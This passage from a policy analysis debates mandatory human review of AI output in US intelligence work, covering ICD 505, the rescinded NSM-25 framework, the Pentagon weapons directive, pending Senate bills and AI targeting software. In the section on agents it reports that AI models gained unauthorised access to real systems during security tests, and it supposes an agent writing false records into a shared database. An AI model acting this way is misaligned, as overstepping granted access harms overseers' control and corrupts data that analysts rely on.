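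The "associated guidance" almost certainly includes the Framework. ICD 505 more likely survives, though the phrase might cover it too, since its text describes the directive as advancing the goals of NSM-25. ICD 505 cites the National Security Act, the 2023 intelligence act and a standing executive order on intelligence as its legal authorities, not NSM-25. The White House also ordered agency heads to update their existing policies to fit the new memorandum, which would make little sense if it had already abolished them.

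On that reading, the provisions that ICD 505 sets out in full are still in force, including the power to reject findings, the notice to recipients, the audits and the registry. It is less clear whether the provisions it borrowed from NSM-25 and its companion Framework still apply. ICD 505 requires the community's risk framework to incorporate, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in those two documents, and it requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with both. A lawyer could argue that the practices became the community's own rules once the chief AI officer had incorporated them, and that they last until someone removes them. Another could reply that the DNI cannot hold agencies to standards that the president has withdrawn. ODNI doesn't appear to have publicly settled the question.

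ICD 505 covers free public tools least. It exempts AI that anyone can use without charge, provided that the agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as the public. Only the section that imports the Framework still applies to such tools. If the imported practices have lapsed, an analyst who summarises foreign newspapers with a free chatbot may be subject to none of ICD 505's AI safeguards, though the standards for finished intelligence would still apply to any resulting report.

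ODNI has amended ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, once, to remove the role of the intelligence community's diversity office. The version Haines first signed gave the head of that office a part in dealing with unintended bias. The amended version cites three of Trump's executive orders of 20 January 2025 and keeps the references to NSM-25. It also keeps a reference to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked the same day, so ODNI has at least once left an obsolete reference in the directive.

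No later amendment appears to be public. An April 2026 version of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed ICD 505 under a notice that the community's policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice can't have referred to NSPM-11, which came two months later.

The community's website doesn't show whether agencies still follow the Framework either. In July 2026, a month after the rescission, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page still listed the Framework beside the 2020 principles. By November the page had become the U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* and listed the Framework as the "SI Framework". The new name evidently came from Trump's September order that agencies replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", described in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Framework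 may have stayed on the page through this edit because agencies still follow it, but an automatic find-and-replace would explain the page just as well.

NSPM-11 did order a replacement. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems, had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to work with the White House budget office and issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. No such policy appears to have become public by early December, but one may exist, because the memorandum doesn't require publication. Biden had ordered that his framework be made public as far as feasible.

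The memorandum calls for the new policy to be consistent, where appropriate, with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 guidance on AI outside national security systems. That guidance requires suitable human oversight and intervention for high-impact uses. If the new policy follows it, the intelligence agencies would again need some form of human oversight, though a person would probably not have to approve each output.

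Once the new policy is out, the agencies must bring their own rules into line with it. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review but sets no deadline for these changes. Much will depend on the current DNI, Jay Clayton, who can amend ICD 505 and who also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He is unusually well placed to add a duty to review AI output, but he would have to reconcile it with a presidential order to remove "unnecessary barriers" to using AI.

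### ICD 505 and the Pentagon directive compared

ICD 505 covers a much wider range of software than the Pentagon directive and leaves far more of the decisions to the agency that uses the software.

| | Pentagon directive (2023 version) | ICD 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in the Defense Department | AI that the 18 intelligence organisations develop, buy or use, with exemptions such as most rules for free public tools |
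| Human role | The design must allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force; no one has to approve each attack | Staff remain accountable and can reject findings; no one has to review each output |
| Prior approval | Senior officials approve some weapons before development and again before service | Each agency approves a system for a given use through its own process |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and new tests after software changes | Tests that are continuous or at intervals the agency chooses, plus periodic audits by the agency |
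| Waivers | The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review for urgent military need | Agencies can waive minimum risk practices and must report this within three days; the status of those practices has been unclear since June 2026 |
| Enforcement | Officials can block a weapon at senior review; Congress receives notice of waivers and of changes to the directive | The community's chief AI officer answers for implementation; no stated penalties |

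## The case for a binding rule, and how far the weapons comparison holds

No legislator, former official or campaign group appears to have publicly called for an intelligence version of the Pentagon directive. People have argued for parts of one, often while discussing other issues. A former CIA briefer has talked about what analysts owe a president, civil liberties lawyers about surveillance, and an Army lawyer about AI that proposes targets. Anyone who wants mandatory human review has to combine these arguments, and nobody has stated some of the positions needed to connect them.

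Such a rule would make most sense for analysis that could be a main reason for using force or for putting someone on a watchlist or under surveillance. Few people would want to require human review of routine work, such as a summary of shipping news.

Congress has come closest to a binding rule. In May 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 3 for a bill that devotes a full title to AI. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), the DNI would have to review how the agencies use AI in the "lethal targeting cycle" and issue policies to reduce the risks. The DNI would also have to write guidance on AI agents, require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting, and report to Congress on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them.

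Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote several of these provisions. According to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, every user, including military personnel, would see the labels, "prompting additional validation where appropriate". Users would still decide whether to validate anything. As the committee describes them, none of the sections requires a person to approve an AI output.

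### Answering for a judgment

Linda Weissgold, who spent 37 years at the CIA and once briefed President George W. Bush, told Breaking Defense that she could not imagine answering a president's question about a judgment with "the black box just told me so". She was not asking for a new rule, and she thinks generative AI can help analysts. But a briefer cannot explain why the agency believes, for example, that there are launchers in a valley unless someone has looked at the evidence behind the AI's answer.

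ICD 505 already holds staff accountable for what they do with AI. Supporters of a binding rule can reply that accountability mostly takes effect after a mistake. Disciplining the analyst who passed on a false launcher count would not undo a strike that followed.

They can also point to the history of today's analytic standards, which the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces to the September 2001 attacks and the false judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required the DNI's office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective, drew on all available sources and followed proper tradecraft. ICD 203 grew out of that requirement. Analysts had been responsible for their own work before both failures, and Congress still decided that they needed common rules. The Senate bill would write ICD 203 into law.

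This precedent supports binding standards better than it supports mandatory review. People wrote, edited and approved the assessments of Iraq's weapons, so human review was already in place. Congress responded with rules about how analysts should reason rather than just adding another approver.

The person who approves an output may also take the blame for a system that someone else designed badly. *The End of the Loop*, by the Army lawyer Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), is the most detailed recent treatment of the subject. It gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or installed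 the system is known to have faced any consequences. An intelligence agency could treat its reviewers the same way, especially if it gave them only a few seconds for each image. A rule that made someone sign for an AI finding would therefore have to give that person the time and information to judge it.

The argument is somewhat different for watchlists and surveillance, because mistakes there are less likely to be corrected later. If lorries are mistaken for launchers, someone may eventually notice. But a traveller whom an AI system wrongly links to a terrorist group may notice only that border officers keep stopping her, and she usually can't see the evidence or correct it. A human check before her name goes on the list is therefore worth more.

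EPIC comes nearest to making this argument. It objects that NSPM-11 replaced a framework that gave high-impact uses of AI extra scrutiny without including anything similar. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the legal protections cover many noncitizens too. EPIC did not ask for a person to approve each AI finding about an individual, but that requirement is a small inference from its complaint.

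### Errors that feed later reports

Analysts gain confidence when separate sources agree. Suppose three reports each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly placing launchers in a valley. If the reports are independent, all three will be wrong less than one time in a hundred. If they all rely on the same AI detection, all three will be wrong one time in five, and their agreement will look just as convincing to a reader.

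Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI, but AI makes it easier to create by accident. One system labels the lorry a launcher and posts the label to a database. A second system summarises the database. An analyst's assistant at another agency then retrieves both the label and the summary, which seem to corroborate each other even though the summary is based on the label.

This argument supports checking output before other systems can use it. Checking only when analysis leaves the agency, as Wayne McCool suggested, would protect policymakers from raw AI text, but the reviewer would have to trace the analysis back through every earlier step to find the mislabelled lorry.

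The number of people involved also matters. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that conventional strike planning brings together many planners with different expertise who check one another. He said an AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. Clark was discussing military planning. Applied to intelligence, his point would be that an agency loses several chances to catch an error when one model does the work of several analysts.

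Officials and legislators have recognised parts of the problem. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's Michael Ellis has said analysts are experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-enabled insights. It also lists basic questions that remain open, such as how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves. An earlier provision recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the DNI to brief Congress on whether the intelligence directives, including ICD 203, give analysts enough guidance on using AI.

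No public case appears to show an AI error spreading through US intelligence reports in this way. The strike on the girls' school in Iran shows that a wrong label can stay in a database until someone acts on it, but nobody has shown that AI produced that label. Until the agencies publish records of their errors, the argument rests on how the systems connect rather than on known failures.

### The power to reject and the duty to look

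DiNapoli objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum for what the human does. It covers both an expert who understands the system and someone who presses a button every time a red light comes on. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that humans in the loop play in automated decisions. These include correcting errors, taking the blame, slowing the process down and preserving a job.

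One of his examples is C-RAM, an Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the task as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to fire.

In another example, this one about intelligence work, a commander asks an analyst for ten priority targets, and she uses an AI platform to help draw up the list. She has some control because she writes the request, but DiNapoli regards that control as an illusion if the platform's own developers don't understand how it chooses. Under ICD 505 she could reject any of the ten, but she would have little basis for deciding which.

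Supporters of a binding rule can build on this by arguing that when analysts reject very few AI findings, a manager can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the software is very accurate or the analysts aren't looking. A duty to examine the evidence and record the result would let the manager distinguish the two. It would also take some discretion away from the agencies. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's head of AI, said in 2025 that the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which leaves the agency to decide when that is.

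DiNapoli wants "meaningful human control", by which he means that people can understand a system and shape its outcomes. They can do so by designing and testing it, operating it, or supervising it, and more of one can make up for less of another. He explicitly denies that someone must review everything the AI reviewed, just as a conductor need not play every instrument. So although his diagnosis supports the case for mandatory review, his remedy could allow well-tested launcher software to post its flags without human approval.

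Others doubt that approval is enough even when someone gives it. Witnesses made this point to Congress on 16 September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If they are right, a rule that required only a signature would achieve little. Experiments can test how well reviewers catch errors when they do look.

### The safeguards that weakened in 2026

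The loss of the 2024 framework was one of several changes that year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the others. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the department took coercive action against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

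NSPM-11 then reduced the suppliers' leverage further. According to *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and bars companies from disabling or modifying a system in government use without prior approval. The article agrees in principle with making commanders and agency heads accountable, but argues that this works only if the people at the top feel bound by the rules. It calls for Congress to put limits into law.

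These changes make the remaining internal rules more important, but they didn't abolish a general duty to review AI analysis, because none existed. Anthropic's contract terms would not have required an analyst to look at the photograph behind an AI's analysis. The loss of the 2024 framework is more relevant because it included warnings and oversight rules for AI-only reports.

A DNI directive would share the weakness that its supporters want to fix, which is that one administration can cancel another's safeguards. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Defense Department directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive branch without Congress's approval. The events of 2026 are therefore a better argument for a statute than for a directive.

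### What agents add

AI agents increase the risk because some steps they take between human reviews can change things outside the agent, such as a record in a shared database.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

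OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety tests. Axios said both cases raised questions about how AI companies secure their test environments.

Anthropic's incident happened because people were mistaken about what the models could access. An intelligence agency might make the same mistake, believing that an AI agent can only read a shared database when it can also write to it. The agent could then add a false record, which analysts elsewhere might take for a real detection.

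But the incident is only indirect evidence about intelligence systems. It happened during a company's security tests, where the models could reach the open internet, whereas agencies keep their classified networks separate from it. The models gained unauthorised access, which is a different failure from misinterpreting a photograph. Modern Diplomacy reports that the NSA uses a Mythos model, so the technology may be similar, but the public doesn't know what the agency allows it to do.

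Instead of requiring human approval of each step, an intelligence agency could limit what its AI agents can access, for instance by letting them read shared databases but not write to them, and test that the limit holds. Human approval would then matter most when an agent's work leaves the closed environment and other people start to rely on it.

### Where the weapons comparison fails

A missile that picks the wrong vehicle kills the people inside it, but a mistaken intelligence paper harms no one until somebody acts on it. If a paper wrongly says that a country has moved its launchers to threaten a neighbour, a colleague with better photographs may correct it the following week. A manager, a briefer, a policymaker and the policymaker's other advisers may also all have a chance to doubt it before anyone fires a shot. The Pentagon directive exists because an autonomous weapon can remove the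 last of these chances, but most analysis leaves them in place.

Retired general David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, similarly told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise argues that human judgment stayed central to targeting in the war with Iran, although AI changed how people exercised it.

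DiNapoli also limits his proposal to targeting, because the results can be lethal, and suggests that targeting rules may be an upper bound for other military uses of AI. On that view, an AI-assisted paper about a country's motives should face lighter rules than a weapon.

Some of the directive's controls have no good equivalent in analysis. A weapon must finish its attack within a set time and area or stop, but a report has no such limits, and nobody can take it back once a president has read it. An agency can send a correction, but only if it discovers the error. The comparison understates the risk from analysis here, because people usually learn quickly that a missile has hit the wrong thing, while a false estimate of another country's intentions can shape policy for years without anyone discovering that it is false.

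The protection that human readers provide is also uneven. A policymaker's advisers can challenge an argument, but they have nothing to challenge if they see only the sentence "launchers have arrived at three sites". Ten readers provide little more protection than one if none of them has opened the photograph behind that sentence.

### Where analysis becomes part of the strike

The comparison is much stronger for targeting. DiNapoli describes the US military's six-step cycle for planned strikes: a commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Target development is largely intelligence work. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) calls the selection and validation of targets a critical function for planners and intelligence analysts,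 and quotes a Pentagon manual warning of "negative strategic repercussions" when they do it carelessly.

Software can now connect these steps directly. In a 2020 Army demonstration, a ground station called TITAN combined data from many sources. A program called Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't govern them. DiNapoli concludes that the Defense Department has no public rules for software that nominates targets unless the software is part of a weapon.

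Israel has used one such system, the Gospel, in war to recommend targets to human analysts. The Israeli military said the goal was for the machine's recommendation to fully match a person's identification, which implies that someone checks. But press reports suggest that AI helped Israel find targets faster than it could attack them, and some question the quality of those targets.

The time available for a check is also shrinking. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an American tool built for that speed. Suppose the launcher in the valley will drive away in ten minutes. The commander sees a box on a map, a label, a confidence score and three ways to attack. He can decide whether a launcher is worth a missile and whether the risk to civilians is acceptable, but he has very little means of checking that it is a launcher,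 because that judgment came from the analytic software, or from an analyst if one looked. The directive's concern with human judgment over the use of force applies to him, but the software or the analyst may already have made the decisive mistake.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accordingly covers AI's role in choosing targets, selecting the means of attack and judging the likely harm to civilians, as well as the weapons themselves. Similarly, Clark said planners used to ask software how to destroy a given object, but now also ask it which objects to attack.

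CSIS takes this reasoning furthest by proposing to treat kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right. Bondar and Mande find support for this proposal in NSPM-11, which describes AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable.

Their proposal could reach further than their formal definition suggests. The definition would exclude a detector that only posts flags, but they add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that might include an NGA detector that feeds a target list. It would not include a CIA system that fed the same list. They don't say how close to the strike a system has to be, which an intelligence rule would have to specify.

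Bondar and Mande want the military to adopt autonomy faster and expect people to move from being in the loop to being on it. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and would pair faster adoption with systematic evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails. Their argument supports bringing targeting software under the weapons rules, but not requiring someone to approve each output.

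Just Security favors tighter definitions over an overhaul of the directive. It notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy on how people use them. If so, a change in doctrine can remove people from a process without any change to the machines.

The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg revealed the unpublished document in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays its report. Previously, a human operator started each action. The new doctrine envisages AI systems starting some steps of the targeting process themselves, under human supervision. The military's Joint Staff said the revision had taken years and drew on lessons from operations and advances in AI.

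A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still control each engagement. That may well be true, but it mainly concerns the strike. AI could start the search, identify the launcher and assemble the case for attacking it, and the official's statement would still be true if a person made the final choice. Humans would then be on the loop rather than in the loop for those earlier steps, which are the ones that most resemble intelligence analysis. It is not public which steps the doctrine lets AI start.

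Both armed services committees have responded with bills that would extend weapons rules to steps before the use of force. The House committee's defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development. Clark called this a "big change". The Senate committee's version would require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a task closer to analysis than launching a weapon is. These bills are about the military, so the CIA would need a separate rule.

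Even where the weapons comparison holds, it does not by itself justify mandatory review, because the Pentagon directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The case for mandatory review has to rest on a narrower argument, that when time is short, the analyst may be the last person able to notice that an AI system has confused a truck with a launcher.

A rule limited to that situation would be a modest change in principle. Whitworth said in 2025 that a human "may" need to double-check the NGA's machine-generated products when they concern targeting or warning, and a binding rule would make that check mandatory. Such a rule would not help the traveller on the watchlist. The argument for protecting her is that she has no way to correct the record, which does not depend on the comparison with weapons.

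## The case against a new mandate

Nobody in government appears to have argued publicly against an intelligence version of the Pentagon directive, probably because nobody has formally proposed one. But officials have defended the present rules and warned about the dangers of slowing down. These are separate objections, since someone could think the current rules are good enough even if review took no time, or admit that the rules have gaps but think that filling them would cause too much delay.

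### Duties that analysts already have

Analysts already answer for what they write, can reject an AI finding, and must meet the standards for finished intelligence. On this view, another directive would repeat those duties in different words. Agency lawyers would have to work out whether following ICD 203 and ICD 505 also satisfied the new directive, and analysts would spend time recording checks they would have made anyway.

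A rule requiring analysts to look at the evidence adds little if explaining the evidence is already part of their job. Ben Huebner, then the head of civil liberties and privacy at ODNI, came close to this position in 2020, when the office published its AI ethics principles. He told reporters that if a cabinet member asks a briefer "How do we know that?", the briefer can never reply that the algorithm said so. "That's just inconsistent with what intelligence is," he said, according to Federal News Network.

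The White House also relies on accountability, but assigns it to more senior officials. Its fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says commanders, directors and agency heads are answerable for meeting the memorandum's obligations "at every level". A defender of this approach could argue that the people who will take the blame should decide how much checking a system needs.

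But accountability after a mistake doesn't ensure that anyone checked the analysis beforehand, and nobody is held accountable for a mistake that is never discovered. The phrase "when appropriate" in ICD 505 also lets agencies decide when staff may challenge a finding.

Some evidence also suggests that the current rules let unchecked work through. In June 2026, The Cipher Brief reported that some AI-generated products were reaching senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". ICD 203 and ICD 505 were both in force at the time. Some of those products may have broken the rules, but the rules probably allowed most of them, as they seem to allow the NGA's machine-generated reports.

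The power to reject a finding is also of little use to an analyst who doesn't doubt it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

The objection about duplication is therefore fairly strong for finished reports but weak for detections and other raw output, which the analytic standards don't cover.

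Even for finished reports, some reformers would rather update the existing standards than add a new directive. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* calls for community-wide standards on using AI tools in analysis, and says they would help keep people accountable for the results. One of its examples is software that tests a conclusion against competing explanations. Analysts are already supposed to do this, but it takes them a long time by hand. ODNI could add standards like these to ICD 203 without requiring anyone to approve each output.

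### Rules that the technology outgrows

The 2020 principles avoided the phrase "human in the loop", which the Pentagon was using in its own AI principles. Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI innovation hub, said the office had not gone further because it was "too early to define a long list of do's and don'ts" when the agencies still had to learn how the technology worked.

Huebner's more practical reason was that the Pentagon was writing for one department, while ODNI needed a document that would suit what were then 17 agencies with different missions and legal powers. ODNI chose to start with principles, then add practical guidance, and then work through examples from particular agencies.

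Huebner also gave an example that a simple approval rule would handle badly. A speech-to-text program trained mostly on one region's dialect will make more mistakes with speakers from another region. An analyst who doesn't know which dialects the developers tested may approve bad transcripts along with good ones. Huebner thought the important question was when a person should be involved and what that person needs to know.

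Souleles illustrated the limits of the technology with the example of aircraft on a runway. He said software could count them reliably but could not determine why there were fewer than the day before or what a country's leaders intended by moving them, and that working this out was the analyst's job.

Six years later, the CIA plans to have AI help draft key judgments, which are often about that kind of question. Souleles was right to be wary of fixed lists. If ODNI had made his distinction a binding rule in 2020, it would have required review of AI explanations but not of AI counts. Requiring review of explanations might have looked pointless then, and exempting counts would look careless now that software posts detections by the million.

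But the same change weakens his case for leaving the matter open. In 2020, people had to make the judgments, whatever the rules said, because the software couldn't. Now that software can at least propose an explanation, somebody has to decide what the analyst must still do. It was reasonable to think in 2020 that it was too early to decide, but the agencies have had six more years to learn.

A mandate could also avoid most of the problem of going out of date by naming uses instead of techniques. Agencies will still nominate targets and add people to watchlists long after they have replaced today's models. But the Pentagon directive has lasted partly because its key word, "appropriate", is flexible, so a rule with stricter review requirements would probably need rewriting more often.

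### The danger of waiting

CIA Director John Ratcliffe sees caution as a risk in itself. "We're going to take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go," he told the Amazon conference in June 2026. He said that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good". He also said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

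Others in and around the government share his impatience. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view inside the White House that security agencies are adopting advanced AI too slowly while rivals such as China try to build their own. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence community could "find itself obsolete before it knows it". He is concerned partly that policymakers expect more from intelligence than the current process can deliver.

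According to The Cipher Brief, an NSA language program identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which lets analysts triage millions of intercepted communications. Suppose one call contains an order to fuel launchers. If every translation has to wait for approval, the call may sit behind thousands of others until the launchers have gone. Without the approval step, an analyst searching for "launcher" would find the call at once, though the translation might contain mistakes.

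This is a good argument against requiring human approval for everything, which few people want. An agency could let translations circulate freely and require a check only when someone uses one to support a strike. It could also send urgent warnings immediately, marked as unreviewed, and have an analyst check them afterwards.

A mandate is hardest to judge for strikes. When a target will drive away in ten minutes, supporters of a mandate most want someone to look at the photograph, but a few minutes' delay may also do the most harm. Both sides could use an example from Ratcliffe's speech. He said the window for capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was "measured in mere minutes", so the intelligence had to be "crystal clear". A slow check could have made the troops miss their chance, but a wrong location would have done so too, because they would have had no time to correct the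 mistake. Ratcliffe did not say what part AI played in the operation.

Ratcliffe's plan to correct course also depends on finding mistakes. A pilot project that crashes gets noticed, but a summary that leaves out an important report may not be, unless someone compares it with the originals. Taking smart risks therefore includes some checking, if only of samples, and Ratcliffe did not explain how the CIA would do it.

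The comparison with rivals is weaker than its prominence suggests. Neither Ratcliffe nor the White House fact sheet gave evidence of how fast Chinese or Russian intelligence services are adopting AI for analysis. A country can also build excellent models that its analysts use badly. A rival service that acts on unchecked AI output will be faster, but it may also be wrong more often.

The objection that a mandate is redundant also conflicts with the objection that it would take too much time. Requiring analysts to check the AI output they rely on should add a lot of work only if they do little checking now. Opponents can reconcile the two objections by saying that the present rules suffice for finished reports, and that delay is the problem for detections and translations. That position is sensible, but it concedes that people don't check most of the raw output.

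### What has slowed the agencies down

The administration's stronger claim is that earlier rules held back adoption. The fact sheet also attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to NSM-25, but gives no example of an intelligence system that the memorandum delayed. It does mention that in May 2026, a month before the rescission, the Pentagon announced agreements to use products from eight leading AI companies on its classified networks.

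Ratcliffe mostly attributed the CIA's delays to purchasing. Before he arrived, he said, the agency could take up to 24 months to acquire a new piece of technology, and then at least nine more to assess its security. The agency has since set up a new purchasing system and let lower-ranking officials make more of the decisions. It made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, and NSM-25 was in force for about five of those months. Not all of these purchases were of AI, and the agency still has to put software into use after buying it. Still, the CIA sped up its purchasing considerably while the Biden rules were in force. Ratcliffe also blamed a culture that put "process over speed", which is closer to the White House's complaint.

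Several inspectors general have audited how the agencies were carrying out the AI provisions of the 2023 intelligence act, as the act required. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were in the early stages of adopting AI. The audit credited the FBI with an AI policy, an AI Ethics Council and an inventory of its AI uses. The main obstacles were budgets, hiring and keeping staff, according to FedScoop's *FBI's AI efforts face funding and workforce barriers, OIG finds*. *Audit Flags Transparency Issues, Bureaucratic Delays* (Kennedy and Perala, 2024) adds government pay, outdated data architecture and old computer systems.

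They also read the audit as a story about bureaucracy, as their title shows, and this reading gives the White House some support. Internal approval of new AI systems may well be one cause of delay at the FBI. But approving a system once, before anyone uses it, is different from approving each of its outputs.

The other audits are broadly similar. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) found that the department had more to do before AI was part of its intelligence work. Its recommendations covered funding, training and procedures for reporting to Congress, according to Smith's *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence* (2024). The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI in April 2025 and faced barriers to adopting it faster, according to Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). At the Department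 of Homeland Security, auditors found an AI strategy but no formal plan for carrying it out, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. That audit covered the whole department, not just its intelligence staff.

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems with how the government buys AI. Officials said they had trouble finding technical experts to judge companies' bids and that the costs of AI were hard to understand. The agencies also didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases. Even so, federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO.

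Security clearances probably make the shortage of experts worse. GAO (2026) found in a July review that ODNI had carried out only one of the 14 recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. Personnel vetting was one of the two areas that still needed attention, and GAO pointed to limits on agencies' ability to accept each other's clearances. The review was not about AI, but a data scientist waiting for a clearance can't work on classified models.

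Taken together, the audits suggest that the delay came mainly from problems with money, staff, old systems and purchasing. The Biden rules may also have contributed, since the Justice and Energy audits came out less than two months after NSM-25, too soon to measure its effects. No auditor could have measured how much a requirement for human approval of AI output would slow an agency down, because no general rule of that kind existed. The evidence gives little support to the claim that past safeguards caused the delay, but it can't show that a new mandate would add little delay.

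Some rules may speed up AI adoption, because an agency that can borrow a tested standard doesn't have to write its own. In March 2026, ODNI was writing a policy framework and common standards meant to accelerate adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

### Jay Clayton's position

DNI Jay Clayton would decide whether to issue a new directive, and he doesn't appear to have said publicly whether human review should be mandatory. The best guide to his views is the written answers he gave before his July 2026 confirmation hearing (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). He promised to approach AI "with discipline and caution" and called it an aid to human analysts, not a replacement. He warned that AI tools can hallucinate or create a false sense of confidence unless agencies test and evaluate them continuously, and he wanted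 their use to be "anchored in human accountability".

Those answers are close to the argument that existing rules are enough. Clayton proposed testing to address errors and relied for a safeguard on accountability, which ICD 505 already provides. He called ICD 203 "a solid foundation", though he also said he would consider whether the analytic process needed new policies. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), he again committed to ensuring that intelligence met the requirements of ICD 203.

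Clayton made a slightly stronger commitment when Senator Mark Warner asked whether he would set up robust testing of AI systems, particularly where their output is the primary basis for decisions that significantly affect privacy, civil liberties or loss of life. He answered yes, "consistent with applicable law and policy". Supporters want mandatory human review for roughly these uses, but Clayton promised to test the systems, not to have a person check their output.

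He was more demanding about foreign assessments, which analysts also can't fully inspect. Asked about Israeli assessments before the war with Iran, he said he would ensure that analysts explicitly evaluated the sourcing, assumptions and possible bias of important foreign assessments, and separated what an ally believed from what the United States could verify. Supporters of a mandate could fairly ask why an AI system's assessment should get less scrutiny than an ally's.

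Clayton also told senators that ODNI should be a lean oversight body, similar to a corporate board, according to MeriTalk. That suggests he would not want his office to supervise reviews at the NGA or the CIA, but under that model ODNI could still set a policy and leave the agencies to carry it out.

His White House role has given few further clues. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump chose him in October to lead a new AI task force. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is focusing on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. This may reflect a preference for existing rules over new ones, but it concerns companies, not intelligence analysts.

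NSPM-11 leaves him some room to require review because, as Insurance Journal (2026) noted, it does not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires.

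## The case for testing and auditing systems instead

Some people want strong safeguards but would not rely on a person checking each output. Under their approach, known as assurance, an agency would have to show that a system works before using it, keep measuring its performance afterwards, and withdraw it if it gets worse.

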